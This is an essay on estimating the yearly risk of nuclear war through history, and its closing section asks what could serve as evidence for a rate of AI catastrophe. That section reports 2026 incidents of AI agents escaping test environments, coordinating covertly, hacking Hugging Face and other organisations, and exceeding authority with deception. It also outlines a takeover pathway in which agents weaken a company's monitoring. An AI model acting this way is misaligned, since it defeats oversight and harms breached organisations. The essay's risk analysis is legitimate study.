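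The timing of false alarms matters because leaders are more likely to believe one when tension is high. Tension may also produce more alarms if forces are on higher alert. If the number of alarms and the chance that leaders believe each one both double, the risk of war from false alarms is four times as high. A year with many alarms and little tension could be safer than a year with a single alarm in a tense month like September 1983.

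Relations then improved quickly. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* traces the change to the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". A 1987 treaty eliminated a category of missiles that included the Pershings, and the START I treaty of 1991 required large cuts in strategic weapons. According to Hellman, the world's arsenals fell from 70,300 warheads in 1986 to 12,700 in 2022.

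The arsenal cuts reduced how many people a war could kill, but they may have done less to reduce the chance of one. Hellman treats the war in Ukraine as evidence that smaller arsenals don't make the world safe on their own. The chance of war between Washington and Moscow probably fell mostly because the two governments had less to fight about.

The Soviet collapse also brought new dangers, including an attempted coup in 1991 and the shelling of the Russian parliament in 1993, which raised doubts about who controlled the weapons. In 1999 Russian troops reached the airport at Pristina, in Kosovo, before NATO forces. An American general gave an order that risked combat with them, but his British subordinate refused, saying he would not start World War III.

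### New nuclear rivalries

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, 24 years after India's first nuclear explosion, and North Korea held its first test in 2006. When several pairs of rivals could each start a nuclear war, the hazard rates of the pairs add. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of war between Washington and Moscow halves from 0.5% a year to 0.25%, while India and Pakistan add 0.3% and the Korean peninsula adds 0.1%. The total rises to 0.65%, although the original rivalry is safer. The chance of a full-scale war between major powers could still be lower, because some wars in South Asia or Korea would stay regional.

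India and Pakistan had already fought three wars by the time they tested nuclear weapons, and they fought again in Kashmir in 1999. Hellman notes that they have about three hundred nuclear weapons between them, and that some studies estimate up to a billion deaths if ash and dust from a war between them blocked sunlight. He also thinks such a war would make one involving the United States and either Russia or China more likely.

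In May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. The National Academies committee had described a chain of events leading from a terrorist attack to a nuclear exchange, and these were its first steps. Neither side used a nuclear weapon. This is some evidence that nuclear states can fight a short war without escalating to nuclear weapons, but also that they are willing to start such a war.

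### Ukraine and the end of arms limits

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began a long war on NATO's border, in which the United States and its allies arm one side and Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons. Hellman was especially concerned that American intelligence had helped Ukraine sink the flagship of Russia's Black Sea fleet and kill about a dozen Russian generals. He asked how the United States would respond if Russia had done the same to it.

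In 2024 Russia widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. According to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), an article on a Vietnamese news site, Russia may now treat an attack by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear power as a joint attack. Ukraine is such a state. A published doctrine is partly a threat, and we can't infer from it how much more likely Russia is to act on it.

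By late 2026 the fighting between Russia and Ukraine had spread. *The Russia-Ukraine war's dangerous divergence* (Croucher, 2026) describes Ukrainian strikes on Russian ships as far apart as Finland and Libya, and three Russian cruise missiles that came down in Poland, a NATO member, in November. At the same time, American officials were talking of a peace deal as early as January 2027. Croucher thinks the spread of the fighting and the talk of a deal may be connected, since each side wants to improve its position before the bargaining ends. If so, the hazard rate could peak shortly before a settlement lowers it.

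In early December Azernews' *Sarov incident raises nuclear stakes as Russia, Ukraine enter new phase* (2026) reported an incident at Russia's Federal Nuclear Centre in Sarov, a centre of weapons research. Russian authorities said it happened at a non-nuclear production site and posed no radiation threat, but an attack or accident at a weapons research centre could still be misread.

The last limits on American and Russian strategic weapons ended on 5 February 2026, when the New START treaty expired. Signed in 2010, it had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for checking compliance. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), arms control specialists Lewis and Stein discuss a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper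 Kommersant, describes the situation as the first time since the 1970s that the two countries have had no arms control treaty, no unspoken understanding and no talks on a new agreement. The 1971 accident agreement is still in force, but it does not limit arsenals.

Russia offered to keep the numerical limits for a year. The United States wants any new deal to include China and does not want to limit its own arsenal while China's grows. Other states have also become less predictable. Soha reports that France will no longer publish the size of its arsenal, and that the Pentagon is studying a strategy with more short-range nuclear options.

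After a treaty lapses, each side knows less about the other and plans for the worst. These effects are likely to be gradual, and the lapse doesn't cause a crisis by itself. China's growing arsenal could also bring it closer to parity with the United States, which is a second concern under power transition theory.

On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and repeated the 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev declaration. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Real cuts in nuclear weapons followed the 1985 declaration, but Reagan and Gorbachev were already negotiating when they made it. The Shenzhen declaration did not mention Ukraine, or Iran, where the United States was in what Croucher's *Trump,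 Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) calls a frozen war of rival blockades.

### What the Doomsday Clock measures

People often use the Doomsday Clock to track this risk. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created it in 1947, and its Science and Security Board decides each year how close to midnight to set it. The Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991. *Doomsday Clock 2026* (Rogers, 2026) reports that the board set it at 90 seconds in 2023 and 2024, 89 in 2025 and 85 in January 2026, the closest ever.

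The Clock expresses the judgement of a group of experts, not a probability. A probability of nuclear war needs a time period, which the Clock doesn't have, and nobody has defined how much risk a minute represents. The 2026 setting is 12 times closer to midnight than the 1991 setting, but this doesn't mean the danger was 12 times greater. The board also considers climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence, so the hands could move forward in a year when the risk of nuclear war fell. The Nation's *Doomsday Clock* (2026) describes it as a way to communicate danger, not a prediction.

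The Clock also moves too slowly to follow a crisis. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, and the *Bulletin* moved it back to twelve in 1963. Its settings are still useful as a record of how informed people saw long-term trends.

### Nye's objection and Hellman's defence

Nye compares international politics to loaded dice to argue against using the same rate every year. He says frightened leaders become more careful and can choose policies that lower the risk. In The Strategist, he adds that even an accident might lower it, if the conflict stayed limited and the shock led governments to take precautions. He thinks nobody knows how strong these effects are, but that the record since 1945 makes a high annual probability unlikely.

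The history partly supports Nye's argument that rivals learn from crises. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. But a crisis can also increase the danger, as when the Soviet Union began a large arms build-up after Cuba. Learning also has to last a long time to offset the danger of the crisis that prompted it. If a crisis with a one-in-three chance of war lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.3%, the lower rate would have to last about 58 years to offset the risk of the crisis. Nye's argument is therefore strongest if crises lead to lasting changes in how rivals behave, rather than a few years of caution.

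Hellman replies that nobody can predict when the next dangerous period will come. In his 2020 comments, he calls a constant rate reasonable for the future and "perhaps the only one possible".

His defence is exactly right in one case. Suppose major crises happen at random, at a steady average rate of one every fifty years, and each has a one-in-three chance of ending in war. Wars then happen at a steady average rate of one every 150 years, or 0.67% a year, and the chance of war over a century is 49%. The constant rate gives the right answer even if we don't know when any crisis will happen.

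The defence fails if the rate of crises or the chance that a crisis ends in war changes over time. Every case in the table starts with the same 0.67% risk, and we chose all the figures for illustration.

| What happens over the century | Chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|
| Crises keep arriving at the same rate | 49% |
| Leaders learn, and crises become 2% rarer each year | 25% |
| A second, equally dangerous rivalry begins after 20 years | 70% |
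| New weapons raise the chance that a crisis ends in war to one in two after 20 years | 61% |

The answer varies from 25% to 70% across these cases, even though we cannot date crises in any of them. Not knowing when crises will come is therefore a reason to ignore their timing, but not to assume that they will keep coming at the same rate. Hellman's constant rate describes a world that never takes steps to reduce the risk, but his 2022 report allows for change. In it, he describes the world as moving among many conditions, some closer to nuclear war and some further away, and hopes that a long series of small steps can bring it to a state of acceptable risk.

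His lists of dangerous episodes give some support for a steady rate. He names twelve between 1961 and 1983, including Cuba, and fourteen between 1991 and 2022, about one every two years in each period. However, three of the entries are war games, and others are long-running disputes, such as the expansion of NATO. The lists include no later crisis as serious as Cuba. If episodes became less likely to turn into major crises after 1962, the risk of war could have fallen even while episodes remained as frequent.

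### Testing the estimate for the Ukraine war

Hellman stopped assuming a constant annual risk once a dangerous period had clearly begun. His October 2022 report put the risk at 1% a year before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and 1% a month during the war. He compared the earlier risk to pulling the trigger once in Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of disaster, about every fifteen years. The wartime risk was equivalent to one pull every fifteen months, which he rounded to one a year.

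By early December 2026 the war had lasted a little over 57 months, and almost 50 months had passed since the report. We can work out how likely the world was, at each rate, to avoid a major nuclear war in that time.

| Risk during the war | No nuclear war since the invasion | No nuclear war since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year (his rate before the war) | 95% | 96% |
| 1% a month | 56% | 61% |
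| One pull every fifteen months | 50% | 55% |
| One pull a year | 42% | 47% |
| 10% a month | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The last column is the fairer test, because Hellman already knew that the first eight months had passed without a nuclear war. Even at one pull a year, the world had almost an even chance of avoiding one in the period since his report, so the fact that it did does not refute him. Someone who in October 2022 thought his pre-war rate and one pull a year were equally likely would now put the probability of one pull a year at about one in three. Hellman also wrote that a risk of 10% a month "might be argued", but the lack of a nuclear war since then all but rules that out.

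The rounding matters because one pull of the trigger a year is a risk of about 17% a year, while 1% a month is about 11%. At one pull a year, the war has already carried as much risk as 87 years at 1% a year, or more than two Cuban crises at the lower of Kennedy's odds. At 1% a month, it has carried as much as 57 years at 1% a year, or more than one such crisis.

Hellman's reasons show that the war in Ukraine was dangerous, but not how dangerous. He mentions American help in killing Russian generals, the likely American response to a nuclear strike, and William Perry's view that the risk was even higher than in 1962. Perry was talking about the use of a single weapon, whereas Hellman was estimating the chance of a major nuclear war. If the chance of escalation after a first use is 10% to 50%, as in Hellman's 2008 paper, the risk of a major war would be a tenth to a half of the risk Perry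 was describing.

A rate for "every year that the war drags on" also treats the war as equally dangerous throughout. Hellman wrote while President Biden was warning of "Armageddon", after Russian forces had suffered serious defeats. Suppose the risk was 1% a month in the first year and 0.2% a month afterwards. The chance of getting this far without a nuclear war would be 81%, and Hellman could have been right about 2022 but wrong about most of the time since. The missiles that fell in Poland are a reason to think the monthly risk has risen again. A settlement would remove much of that risk, but New START would still have lapsed and Russia might keep its wider nuclear doctrine, so the risk could be higher after the war than before it.

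## How campaigners used the argument and how governments responded

Hellman had been campaigning for four decades when he compared the war in Ukraine to one pull of the trigger a year, and he had started before he did any of the arithmetic. In 1980, according to Stanford Magazine's *How Risky Is Deterrence* (2008), he joined a "quest for meaning" group led by Harry Rathbun, a Stanford business professor, and his wife Emilia. He says in The Stanford Daily's *Focusing on the nuclear threat* that before then he was a typical professor of electrical engineering with little interest in nuclear weapons.

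### Beyond War

The Rathbuns' organisation, Creative Initiative, began with seminars on the meaning of life in the early 1960s and later took up pollution, drug abuse and nuclear power. In 1982 some members saw *The Last Epidemic*, a film arguing that nobody could survive a nuclear war. The group, then about a thousand people, ended all its other courses and projects to work on the nuclear threat, according to its successor, the Foundation for Global Community. They called the new movement Beyond War. Bond's *Beyond War* (1986) describes the founders as affluent Californians who had watched the arsenals grow despite demonstrations by a million people and decided to re-educate much of the human race instead.

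The Los Angeles Times profile *Beyond War* reported that by September 1985 the movement had 400 full-time unpaid workers and 8,000 active supporters. Seventeen families had moved from the Palo Alto area to other states for a year to start local groups. At a typical evening meeting, a volunteer dropped three metal pellets into a washtub to represent all the firepower used in the Second World War, then poured in 18,000 more to represent the arsenals of the day. The pouring took about a minute and made a terrible noise. He then asked the guests to give up three illusions: that people could survive another world war, that someone or something would prevent one, and that a single person could not make a difference.

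Hellman took leave from Stanford to work unpaid for Beyond War. He organised his 1985 paper around the same three illusions, and thanked the movement's volunteers for discovering how important those illusions were. He wrote his proof that nuclear war was inevitable to answer the second illusion and support a message the movement was already spreading. This history helps explain why he drew such a sweeping conclusion from the mathematics, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

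### Why only an end to war seemed enough

If any yearly chance above zero makes nuclear war eventually certain, a safer policy only delays it. Hellman accepted this and wrote that humanity would not survive in the long run even with a new, lower-risk strategy. For the same reason, he rejected a freeze on nuclear arsenals and a cut from 50,000 weapons to 25,000 in his later essay. He thought people had to abandon "the mentality of war" altogether, including small wars and threats of force.

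Both the conclusion and its proof depend on unlimited time. For a child who lives 85 years, halving a 1% annual risk lowers the chance of seeing a nuclear war from 57% to 35%. A government that achieved this would get no credit under an argument that considers only whether war eventually happens.

Hellman admitted that he could not prove people were capable of ending war, but he argued that we should assume they are. If we assume the opposite, he reasoned, we will not survive even if we could have, so there is "nothing to be lost" by the hopeful assumption. But a country that acted on it might disarm while its rival did not, or neglect modest measures such as coded locks and hotlines.

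Beyond War's own supporters found the idea hard to accept. At one training day, a woman said that she agreed with it but would be the first to write a cheque if Israel were attacked. The organisers told the Los Angeles Times that campaigning in Nicaragua or South Africa would be futile, because they could do little once armed conflict had begun. The movement was therefore recruiting mostly in places where wars were unlikely to start.

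More than 20,000 people eventually took part. When the Cold War ended, the movement widened its focus, and it changed its name in 1991. Writing later for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American group that seeks to abolish nuclear weapons, Hellman said he was horrified to see public concern disappear. By his reasoning, people should have kept worrying, because even a much lower risk adds up over time. Most people had presumably worried because the superpowers were hostile, and they stopped when relations improved.

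### The call for a calculation

In autumn 2007, Hellman decided that the two sides were not addressing each other's views. People like him found the danger so obvious that they "had not bothered to analyze it", he told Stanford Magazine, while others thought that 63 years without a world war put the risk near zero. He wrote a statement asking scientists around the world to carry out in-depth risk analyses of nuclear deterrence and to raise an alarm if the results justified it. Seven prominent people endorsed it, including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Martin Perl, the former Stanford president Donald Kennedy, and Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency.

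Hellman said the studies would determine whether society was right to do nothing, draw attention to the problem if it was wrong, and identify the most likely ways for deterrence to fail. He also saw a tactical advantage. Critics had called even a nuclear test ban too risky, but they could hardly say that of a study, which changes no weapons or plans.

His goal had changed as well. In the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation article, he proposed halving the risk, then halving it "again, and again, and again" until it was a thousand times lower, which takes ten halvings. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the chance of nuclear war over the century would be 18% instead of 63%, with more than half of the 18% in the first decade. Under this approach, partial reductions in risk count as progress, which they did not in the 1985 argument.

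Hellman told Stanford Magazine that the project took no position on a test ban, abolition or world peace. He told readers who wanted abolition that the world could find out whether it was necessary as the risk fell, without anyone having to call for it. These statements are consistent, but a defender of existing policy could reasonably suspect that the campaign expected abolition to prove necessary.

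### Reactors, parachutes and revolvers

To make small yearly probabilities easier to grasp, Hellman compared them with familiar dangers. In 2008 he estimated the risk at 0.02% to 0.5% a year, and wrote that this was as dangerous for each person as having 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants built around their home.

That comparison uses the design standard for a modern reactor, a chance of catastrophic failure below 0.0001% a year. The actual record is much worse. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactivity, and two such accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years is a rate of 0.01% a year. At that rate, the equivalent is 2 to 50 plants. Hellman leaves out Chernobyl because it had no containment vessel, and excluding it raises the range to 4 to 100. The number would rise again if we compared the chances of dying, because a full-scale nuclear war would probably kill you and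 an accident at a nearby reactor probably would not.

The skydiving comparison equates a 1% yearly risk with three jumps a day. The odds are accurate, but skydivers choose to jump and can stop. Hellman answers that the whole world is "in the harness with you".

Russian roulette is his most vivid image and his least neutral. The odds are the same at every pull, and the player can reduce the risk only by stopping. Accepting the image therefore means accepting a constant risk, the assumption Nye disputes.

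### From "too risky" to a policy

If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, a better policy could lower it by at most that much, but we can't work out from the figure which policies are better. Scouras observes that American presidents have used the fear that deterrence might fail to justify very different plans. Reagan proposed missile defences in 1983, George W. Bush proposed striking "rogue" states first in 2002, and Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons in 2009.

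The risk consultant Robert Charette raised this problem in comments reposted on Slashdot by asking how many wars there would have been without nuclear weapons. As a rough estimate, suppose that nuclear weapons have prevented all general wars since 1945, and that without them such wars would start at Lundgren's earlier rate of 2.5% a year. If each killed 50 million people, about as many as the Second World War by Hellman's count, they would kill an average of 1.25 million people a year. If a full-scale nuclear war would kill a billion people, deterrence would lead to the same average number of deaths if the risk of such a war were 0.125% a year.

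Hellman himself says that countries would face great pressure to rebuild nuclear weapons during a war. If one in ten general wars became a full-scale nuclear war because countries rebuilt their weapons, the break-even risk would rise to about 0.36% a year.

On these assumptions, abolition would save lives if the present risk is 1%, as Hellman thinks, but would cost lives if it is 0.11%, the Lloyd's figure. The break-even point would be lower if, as Mueller thinks, the major powers would have avoided a general war anyway. Scouras warns against multiplying likelihood by consequences for nuclear war, because the product hides the difference between a rare catastrophe and a frequent smaller one. The world recovered from losing 50 million people but might not recover from losing a billion.

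The same gap affects the dispute between McNamara and Schlesinger. Hellman takes Schlesinger's remark about needing deterrence "more or less in perpetuity" to mean that he found the risk acceptable. But Schlesinger could have thought the risk was high and still believed that every alternative was worse. McNamara could have been right that deterrence will eventually fail, even if he had no safer policy to offer. An estimate of the present risk would help both men but could not settle their disagreement.

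In his 2020 comments, Hellman replies that we can't judge a change without knowing the existing risk. Suppose a measure removes a tenth of the existing risk but adds a new risk of 0.01% a year. The measure is a bad idea if the existing risk is 0.0001% a year and a very good one if it is 1%. He is right, although someone still has to estimate the new risk.

Hellman also proposes starting with steps that add almost no risk. William Perry and the arms control advocate Tom Collina recommend ending the president's sole authority to launch, banning launch on warning and retiring all land-based missiles, but some experts think these changes would make war more likely. Hellman suggests first examining the assumptions behind current policy, which changes no weapons and which he calls "risk-free". For example, he points out that Sarah Palin, as a vice-presidential candidate in 2008, called for Americans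 to be prepared to fight Russia over Georgia, though investigators later found that Georgia had fired first. He also recalls that during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, Henry Kissinger kept the British prime minister from speaking to President Nixon because Nixon was drunk.

Correcting mistaken beliefs about an adversary has few drawbacks. Keeping a drunken president from ordering a launch would be harder, because a rule requiring a second person's consent might also slow a response to a real attack.

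His most convincing suggestion is to focus on making major crises rarer. Charette's objection is weak here, because fewer crises should mean fewer conventional wars as well as nuclear ones.

### What rate would be acceptable

In 1955 a US Army office studied how often the United States should tolerate an accidental nuclear explosion on its own soil. Its analysts listed the country's major disasters over the previous fifty years and worked out how large a nuclear explosion would have done the same damage. They reasoned that because the country had survived those disasters, it could survive nuclear explosions at a similar rate.

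The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained a 1957 report that reproduces the Army's figures. Hellman attributes the report to the weapons laboratory Sandia in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, while Schlosser credits the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project in his notes. We calculated the last two columns of the table from the acceptable rates.

| Size of explosion | Acceptable accidents per year | Average interval | Chance of at least one in ten years |
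|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.01% |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 0.00005 | 20,000 years | 0.05% |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | 3,300 years | 0.3% |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 0.002 | 500 years | 2% |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 0.008 | 125 years | 8% |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 0.05 | 20 years | 39% |

Together, these rates allow one accidental nuclear explosion in the United States about every seventeen years. The 1957 report called the figures debatable. It predicted that the public would see earthquakes as tragic but unavoidable, and would blame a nuclear accident on "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists.

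Hellman found that the acceptable rate of accidental explosions rises by roughly a factor of 4.6 for each tenfold drop in explosive power. This fits a simple model in which deaths grow with the area destroyed. He estimated that natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year. If one explosion of over 10 megatons every 100,000 years matched that toll, a single accident would kill 50 million people, almost a third of the population at the time. He took the figure as a sign of sloppy work.

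He then applied the same criterion to nuclear war, though he said he did not necessarily agree with it. A full-scale war that killed 100 million Americans would have to happen less than once in 200,000 years, or 0.0005% a year, to kill no more people on average than natural disasters do. For a terrorist bomb that killed 100,000, the limit would be 0.5% a year. Hellman notes that some people would argue for a lower limit on full-scale war, because it might end humanity and the loss would then include unborn generations.

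In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, he wrote that his preliminary analysis put the risk of nuclear war at no less than 100 times this limit, and possibly 1,000. The low end of his 2008 range, 0.02%, is only 40 times the limit.

Other criteria give other limits. Hellman suspects that most people would insist on 0.01% a year or less, and he has asked whether 0.001% or 0.0001% would be low enough. His conclusion doesn't depend much on which limit is chosen, because most published estimates of the risk, including many far below his own, are above even 0.01%.

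However, all these limits leave out what people get in return for the risk. A country can reject a reactor that fails the safety standard and generate electricity another way. If no available policy would bring the risk of nuclear war below 0.01% a year, the limit can show that the situation is bad, but governments must still choose the least dangerous policy.

### The path to section 1674

In June 2008 Hellman began discussing his proposal with Scouras, then chief scientist of an office in the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Scouras writes that the conversations raised doubts about whether scientists or security specialists were ready for a full study. The discussions also produced the idea of first asking whether anyone could assess the risk at all, and Scouras later led a project on that question at Johns Hopkins University.

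Hellman (2011), in *How risky is nuclear optimism*, proposed that Congress request a risk analysis from the National Academies. The Academies were then studying the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and Hellman noted that a study of nuclear war had to come before the disaster. Eight years later Congress included such a request in section 1674 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020. According to Scouras, who served on the resulting committee, Hellman's proposal "ultimately led to" the study.

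Hellman persuaded Congress to put the question to the institution he wanted, and he asked its committee to say how great the risk was, whether it was acceptable and how to reduce it. The committee assessed methods of risk analysis instead and declined to estimate the risk.

The campaign's traceable effects are on the analysis of nuclear risk, on which the government now has two National Academies reports, rather than on weapons. Nuclear policy moved little in the direction Hellman hoped for. When Hellman wrote his 2021 chapter, the president still had sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration considered a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and rejected it as carrying an unacceptable level of risk. This kind of reasoning had led Hellman to ask for a study in 2008. The later expiry of New START had more to do with relations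 among the United States, Russia and China than with any calculation of nuclear risk.

### Numbers that alarm and numbers that persuade

Critics have accused several sources of nuclear risk figures of serving a cause. Scouras suggests that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* may have set its Doomsday Clock partly to promote arms control treaties or draw attention to itself. He also notes that policy advocates used the Lugar survey to argue for important decisions, and that almost everyone who cited it did so uncritically. The survey report highlighted the average answer, a 29% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, but omitted the standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, which would have made the wide disagreement among respondents more obvious.

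Hellman deliberately chose cautious figures for his published 2008 calculation, but his popular writing was less careful. In the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation article, he said the risk was "literally thousands of times" greater than acceptable, although his published range works out to 200 to 5,000 times the reactor standard. In the 1980s he quoted Kennedy as estimating the odds of "nuclear war" in the Cuban crisis, but the original quotation refers only to "war".

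In the Federation of American Scientists article, he put the Lugar survey "in the 10% per year range", but the average answer comes to 3.4% a year and the median to 2.2%. To the nearest power of ten, the average just rounds to 10%, and the median does not. All these differences make the danger look greater. They are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, but they make it easier for opponents to dismiss the more careful work.

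People who repeat a striking number can also leave out the assumptions behind it. *A 10% chance of nuclear apocalypse*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, reported that everyone has a 10% chance of dying in a nuclear explosion. This was probably Hellman's rounded lifetime figure, given without the 0.1% yearly risk it assumes. The article then dismissed his estimates because their accuracy was "impossible to know".

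The campaign provides only anecdotal evidence about whether such figures persuade people. Nobel laureates signed the statement and Congress ordered a study, which suggests some influential people took the argument seriously. Hellman expects officials' scepticism to give way to acceptance. He cites George Apostolakis, a former nuclear regulator, who says this has happened with every application of probabilistic risk assessment he has observed. Those earlier applications probably had more accidents and equipment failures to learn from than deterrence does.

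Public inaction may not be due to people underestimating the risk. Most of the people Hellman has polled already share his estimate of about 1% a year, though he may influence their answers by offering only 10, 100 and 1,000 years as choices. If most people really hold this view, they believe the risk is about a hundred times higher than the most he thinks they would accept, yet few have demanded a change in policy. Hellman told Stanford Magazine that no president would touch the issue without a public outcry.

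## What could serve as evidence for a rate of AI catastrophe

To estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war, Hellman could draw on past crises and the memories of the people who managed them. Compounding a risk of AI catastrophe also requires a yearly figure to start from. Writers on AI often mention nuclear weapons, but few explicitly use the yearly-risk argument, and those who compound an AI risk have mostly relied on judgement for that figure.

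### Who has used the nuclear case, and who has compounded

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons have little to do with yearly risk. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials look to the Manhattan Project, the brief American nuclear monopoly and deterrence theory for lessons about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every field of thought. A 2023 open letter from the Center for AI Safety, quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), urged governments to treat extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but gave no probability for it.

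Sceptics also compare AI risk with nuclear war. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* calls nuclear war a more tangible concern than AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers any estimate a wild guess but thinks an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) comes closer to Hellman's reasoning. It retells the 1962 Soviet submarine incident, claims that any other submarine in Cuban waters that day would have launched the torpedo, and concludes that "luck rather than wisdom" has saved humanity from nuclear war. It relies on the more alarming of the two accounts of the incident. It then warns that AI could become similarly destructive, but it gives no rate.

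Two online essays use Hellman's image of Russian roulette. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* imagines playing a hundred times in a row for a million dollars a turn, and concludes that if we keep allowing a risk of extinction, from AI or anything else, we "as good as guarantee" it. This argument has the same gap as Hellman's 1985 proof, because it assumes that the risk never falls towards zero. *The unknowable catastrophe* more carefully separates a player who pulls the trigger once, whose risk does not compound, from one who must do so every year, and asks which of them resembles a society developing AI.

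The clearest use of compounding comes from proposals to slow AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that governments might require each company to incur "less than 1% existential risk per month". A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%, which is more than the yearly risk of nuclear war that Hellman thought history had ruled out. Five companies at the limit would create a risk of about 45% in a year if their risks were independent. Both figures assume that companies operate at the limit, and they might stay well below it.

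The economist Li Gan turned such proposals into a model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). It covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The monthly hazards add up to a total H, as they did for nuclear war. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and H is about 1.39, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. Safety research lowers the hazard of every later AI model, and one of Gan's slower schedules reduces the probability to 8%.

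The 75% is an input to this model. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and says that the scenario uses the group's judgements, not estimated parameters. With 10% instead, H would have been about thirteen times smaller. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a similar model with the same 75% in its baseline, but that figure also comes from calibration, so the two models do not confirm each other.

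*Safety Cases* (2024) considers and rejects the compounding formula for AI, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where each of n subsystems has a chance p of causing an unacceptable outcome. One reason is that developers may notice a failed attempt and guard against the next one, much as Nye expects frightened leaders to become more careful.

### The incidents of 2026

The closest AI counterparts to Hellman's initiating events are cases where AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, acted on outside computers without permission. The largest happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

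METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest counts. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another, and had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators had some 1,300 transcripts to analyse and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

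The rate we get from these numbers depends on what we count. About 58% of the agents that communicated joined the attack, but at most 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI launched did. We could also count the whole episode as one event in one round of testing.

Anthropic disclosed around the same time that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. According to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026), a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the open internet. To calculate a rate from this, we would need to know how many tests ran with that error.

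Some incidents happened outside tests. *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that an agent got past the controls on a government statistics site, but there was no sign that it reached patient records. Spain's data protection authority received its first report of a breach by an AI agent acting on its own. The agent had altered personal data and reached invoices. The authority's deputy director said that one notification "does not allow us to establish a statistical trend". In December, *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the search company Perplexity had blocked an agent seeking its cloud credentials, while related attacks had obtained credentials at two other companies.

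These cases may belong to different accident chains. The OpenAI agents in July did something their operator had not wanted. If a criminal directed the agent that targeted Perplexity, that case is closer to an ordinary cyberattack with better tools, and it is weak evidence about whether developers can control their own systems. Counting all the incidents as one kind of initiating event would mix two dangers that lead to catastrophe by different routes.

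METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and used deception. METR adds cases as it finds them, so the total depends partly on how hard people look and what companies disclose. Baum and colleagues had the same problem with their 60 nuclear incidents.

Barrett and colleagues had better data for false alarms because NORAD logged them all under a fixed procedure. No comparable log exists for AI agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents involving AI agents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

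### Steps that nobody has observed

An unauthorised intrusion is a long way from catastrophe, and Hellman's method requires a probability for each step between them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives one account of these steps in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), which she writes reflects her personal views. First, agents would establish a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company. They would then weaken its security and monitoring and draw in newer models, until they controlled the company and its AI development. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on these systems, which would make it possible for the agents to seize power.

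Suppose, for illustration, that one incident as serious as the July attack happens each year, and that these three steps are equally likely.

| Chance of each of the three later steps | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% |

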